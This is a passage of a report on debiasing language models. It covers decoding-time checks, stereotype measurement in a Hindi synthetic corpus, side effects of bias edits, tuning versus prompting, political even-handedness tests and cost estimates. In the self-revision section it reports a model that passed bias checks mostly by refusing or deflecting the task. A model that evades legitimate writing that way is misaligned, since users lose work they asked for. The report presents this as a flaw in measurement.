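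*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) tests a more elaborate method that also needs no access to the weights. A second model evaluates each word as the first model writes it, and the first model replaces the word if it is biased. To save work, the first model initially checks whether the word could carry any bias at all. With GPT-4o-mini, this check flagged 13% of words, and the total work was about double that of ordinary writing. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it flagged 95%, so it saved almost no work. The example model is closer in size to Gemma, so its builder should expect the check to save little there too.

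### Reversing stereotypes in a Hindi corpus

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, tried to reduce bias in the data itself. The team, mostly from the Indian AI company Krutrim, generated 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in ten Indian languages, nearly as much as the example model trains on.

They checked the Hindi part with the Word Embedding Association Test. They first trained fastText, the program behind DCLM-Baseline's filter, to give similar lists of numbers to words used in similar contexts. The test then measures how much closer one group's words are to pleasant words than another group's are, and divides the difference by the spread across all the group words. The result, called an effect size, is 0 when there is no difference. They treat values above about 1 as strong stereotyping.

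Much of the text scored above 1. The effect for religion was 1.73 in how-to guides, reflecting stereotypes about Hindus and Muslims. The effect was 1.58 for gender in stories and 1.09 for caste in text written from the viewpoint of invented people. The models that wrote the corpus evidently reproduced prejudices without being prompted to.

The team then looked for stereotyped passages about religion in the textbook-style text. For each group word, it replaced about 20 of them with passages that reversed the association. The effect size fell by 4%, from 1.34 to 1.29. This is weak evidence for the team's claim that the approach is scalable, and nobody trained a language model on the altered text to see whether its answers changed. The replacements also associated Hindus with negative qualities. A builder who copies this method should write fair passages about both groups, since otherwise the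 replacements add new prejudices to the corpus.

Rewriting web pages reduced bias more. In the same style of text, the effect size was 1.43 for the original web documents and 1.14 for the synthetic text based on them. Someone who already plans to pay for rewriting may therefore also get some debiasing, but the effect size was still above 1 after rewriting.

### "No Free Lunch"

Chand and colleagues ran the broadest test of side effects. They applied four methods to ten models from seven families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each experiment they targeted one of the four kinds of bias in StereoSet (gender, profession, race and religion) and then measured all four, for a total of 160 experiments and 640 measurements.

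The four methods were BiasEdit, logit steering, activation patching, and a prompt that warned against the targeted stereotype. Logit steering removed a direction from the second-last layer, and activation patching removed it from the last five layers.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the untargeted biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases, which is an average of almost one of the three untargeted biases per experiment. Targeting race lowered the combined score by an average of 1.7 points on race and 3.2 on profession. Targeting profession lowered the combined score on profession by 3.2.

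These figures don't show how often stereotyping itself increased, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and the drop was generally largest in the smaller ones. The team reports many experiments in which the targeted stereotype weakened while another grew stronger, but gives no count. Qwen 2.5 3B became both more stereotyped and less coherent on average.

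The team's explanation is that a model's representations of gender, race, religion and profession overlap, so changing one disturbs the others. The same kind of overlap made toxicity hard to remove in the 4chan experiment. Religion was the most easily disturbed, though this may be partly because it had few test items.

A simpler problem is that most of the methods hardly worked. The table shows how often each one lowered the stereotype score it targeted.

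| Method | Targeted score fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 29 of 40 experiments |
| Prompt | 18 of 40 |
| Direction removed from five layers | 17 of 40 |
| Direction removed from one layer | 14 of 40 |

A random change would lower the score about half the time, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. It also had an advantage, because the team trained its helper networks on StereoSet examples. For the other three methods, the results mostly show side effects without a reliable benefit, so they don't establish that successful debiasing always has side effects.

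The setup may also have been unfair to some methods. Seven of the ten models were base models, which are poor at following instructions, so a warning in the prompt had little chance of helping. The team also edited the same layer in every model, although BiasEdit had found that the best layer varies. The study covers only methods applied after training, so it doesn't show whether changing the corpus has similar side effects.

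### Debiasing with little loss

Xu and colleagues got better results with models that already worked as assistants. They tried eight methods on up to seven models and judged the answers users would see, whereas Chand and colleagues had compared probabilities. The table averages the results for the four ordinary open assistants, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of bias-free answers, and the last gives the change in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

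| Method | BBQ | Conversations | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% | |
| Warning in the prompt | 66% | 91% | Not tested |
| Model revises its answer | 75% | 87% | Not tested |
| Model rewrites the question first | 88% | 76% | Not tested |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 95% | Not tested |
| SFT | 56% | 74% | −0.1 |
| DPO | 62% | 74% | −0.1 |
| Task vector | 83% | 74% | −14.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 44% | 60% | +0.5 |

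Fine-tuning barely reduced the models' ability, but SFT didn't reduce bias on BBQ and DPO reduced it only slightly. The task vector reduced bias on BBQ much more but badly damaged the models. Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to reward helpfulness and penalise harm, made bias worse. The team suspects that the reward for helpfulness made models less likely to answer that they couldn't tell.

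The prompts did best overall and worked better on larger models, but the team didn't check whether the prompts made ordinary answers worse. The BBQ questions also offered only the two people as answers, so a model had to go beyond the options to say it couldn't tell. A score near 50% may therefore mean that a model guesses without favouring the stereotype.

Reducing one type of bias can worsen others, but it can evidently reduce them too. DPO on gender examples alone reduced bias on BBQ about as well as DPO on examples of all the bias types together.

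In October 2026, Saito and colleagues reported much larger gains from fine-tuning. They tuned LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 BBQ questions and tested it on 10,000 others. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at a time, in any order. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average bias score on ambiguous questions from 0.171 to 0.030. When the team added a penalty for giving group words such as "man" and "woman" different probabilities where the text doesn't settle which one applies, the score fell to 0.001. Neither version did significantly worse on general knowledge or following instructions.

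Saito and colleagues' result probably differs from Xu and colleagues' more because of the examples than because of the type of model. Xu and colleagues tuned on StereoSet and tested on BBQ, while Saito and colleagues used BBQ for both. Fine-tuning seems to reduce bias on the kind of question it trains on, and may do little for other kinds. A builder should therefore write tuning examples that look like real requests, and check the result with a different test.

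LLaDA's bias was also strongest in categories that many builders don't test. Before tuning, its score was 0.465 for age, 0.366 for physical appearance and 0.361 for social class, but only 0.039 for gender and 0.029 for race. StereoSet covers none of the three worst categories. The scores changed by more than 40% depending on the settings used to generate text, such as how many positions the model filled at once, and most of this variation remained after tuning. A test is therefore only informative if it uses the same settings as the finished service.

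### Asking the model to revise its answer

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, September 2026) tested self-revision on three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five techniques that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice in people. One has the model imagine somebody who contradicts the stereotype, and another has it take the point of view of the person being stereotyped.

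For Llama 3.1 8B, revision lowered the StereoSet stereotype score from 58.3 to 45.1. This is closer to the ideal of 50, but the model now slightly favors anti-stereotypical answers. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the bias score fell from 7.4 to 2.3, where 0 is ideal. Accuracy on reasoning tests didn't fall. Fine-tuning the model on 500 worked examples of the techniques did little by itself but improved the results further when combined with revision.

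Revision took 2.01 to 2.03 times as long as answering once, because the model runs twice. Llama's average time rose from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds.

The method did much less for free writing. When Llama continued sentences about people from different groups, 10.7% of its continuations were negative without revision and 10.3% were negative with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller test with 50 prompts, fine-tuning and revision together almost eliminated harmful content, but mostly because the model avoided the task. The judge's score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. A model that refuses to describe anyone will pass many bias tests, so builders need to count refusals as well as stereotypes.

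### Demographic fairness and political even-handedness

Every test so far measures bias as unequal treatment of demographic groups. Many people, including some in the US government, instead call a model unbiased if it treats political opinions alike.

Anthropic measures political even-handedness with paired prompts, which make requests on the same topic from opposing political positions. A pair might ask for the best case for stricter gun laws and for looser ones. If the model writes a spirited essay for one side and a cautious paragraph for the other, it isn't even-handed. The test also measures how well an answer acknowledges opposing views and how often the model refuses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic has automated the test to cover thousands of prompts.

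OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test in which the company scores realistic, open-ended conversations for several kinds of bias it has seen in its models' behaviour. The test leaves out answers that depend on web search, so a model could do well and still favour one side's news sites when it searches.

Both companies report good results for their own models, but the choice of judge affects such results. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts that Claude had graded, the two disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

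Reducing bias can conflict with reflecting the world as it is. StereoSet's ideal score of 50 means that a model should find a female nurse and a male nurse equally likely. Most nurses are women, so someone who wants the model to match the world could call that target a bias, while someone who worries about a careers adviser steering boys away from nursing could defend it. More data can't settle this, because they disagree about what the model is for. BBQ avoids some of the problem because its right answers depend on what the text says about two particular people.

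Reducing stereotypes can also make a model one-sided in the arguments it produces. A model tuned heavily against racial stereotypes may argue against affirmative action less readily than for it. A builder who tests only for stereotypes would miss this.

In the United States, the dispute affects who can sell to the government. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order counts the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output as a fault, and a critic might describe some of the methods above that way. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic published its test in the middle of this campaign against "woke AI".

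A small builder can test for both kinds of bias. Generating 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each with the example model costs a few cents in compute, and Anthropic has released its method. The main expense is having people with different politics read the pairs that are hard for the automatic judge to score.

### Tuning or revision for the example model

Whether DPO or self-revision is cheaper depends on how many answers the model will give. The compute for DPO costs under $5, but somebody should read at least 1,000 of the preference pairs before training, which takes 33 hours and costs $1,000 at $30 an hour. After training, each answer costs the same as before.

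Self-revision has no upfront cost, but Raj and colleagues found that it added 0.76 GPU hours per 1,000 answers of up to 64 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, or $3.42 at the list price of $4.50 per hour. This overestimates the cost for a busy service, because they used an older chip, which usually rents for less, and handled one request at a time. If the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training, and the second pass read 300 tokens and wrote 64, the cost would be about 2 cents per 1,000 answers.

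| Extra cost | 10,000 answers | 100 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on bias pairs | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Self-revision, one request at a time | $34 | $342,000 |
| Self-revision, at training efficiency | Under $1 | $2,000 |

A research group whose model answers a few thousand questions should therefore use revision. A popular service would save money with DPO but would probably reduce bias less. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DPO raised the share of bias-free answers on BBQ by 4 points, compared with 17 for revision.

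A warning in the prompt may be better value at either scale. In the same tests it gained 8 points on BBQ and 22 in conversations, more than DPO on both. Reading 50 extra tokens for each of 100 million answers would cost about $270 if the hardware ran as efficiently as it does in training. The builder could save revision for requests where a wrong assumption about someone would do real harm, such as summarising job applications.

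People who download the model can leave out the warning or the second pass, just as they can leave out steering. Only changes to the data or the weights stay with a published model, so its builder should probably pay for DPO despite the smaller gain, using training examples close to what users will ask.
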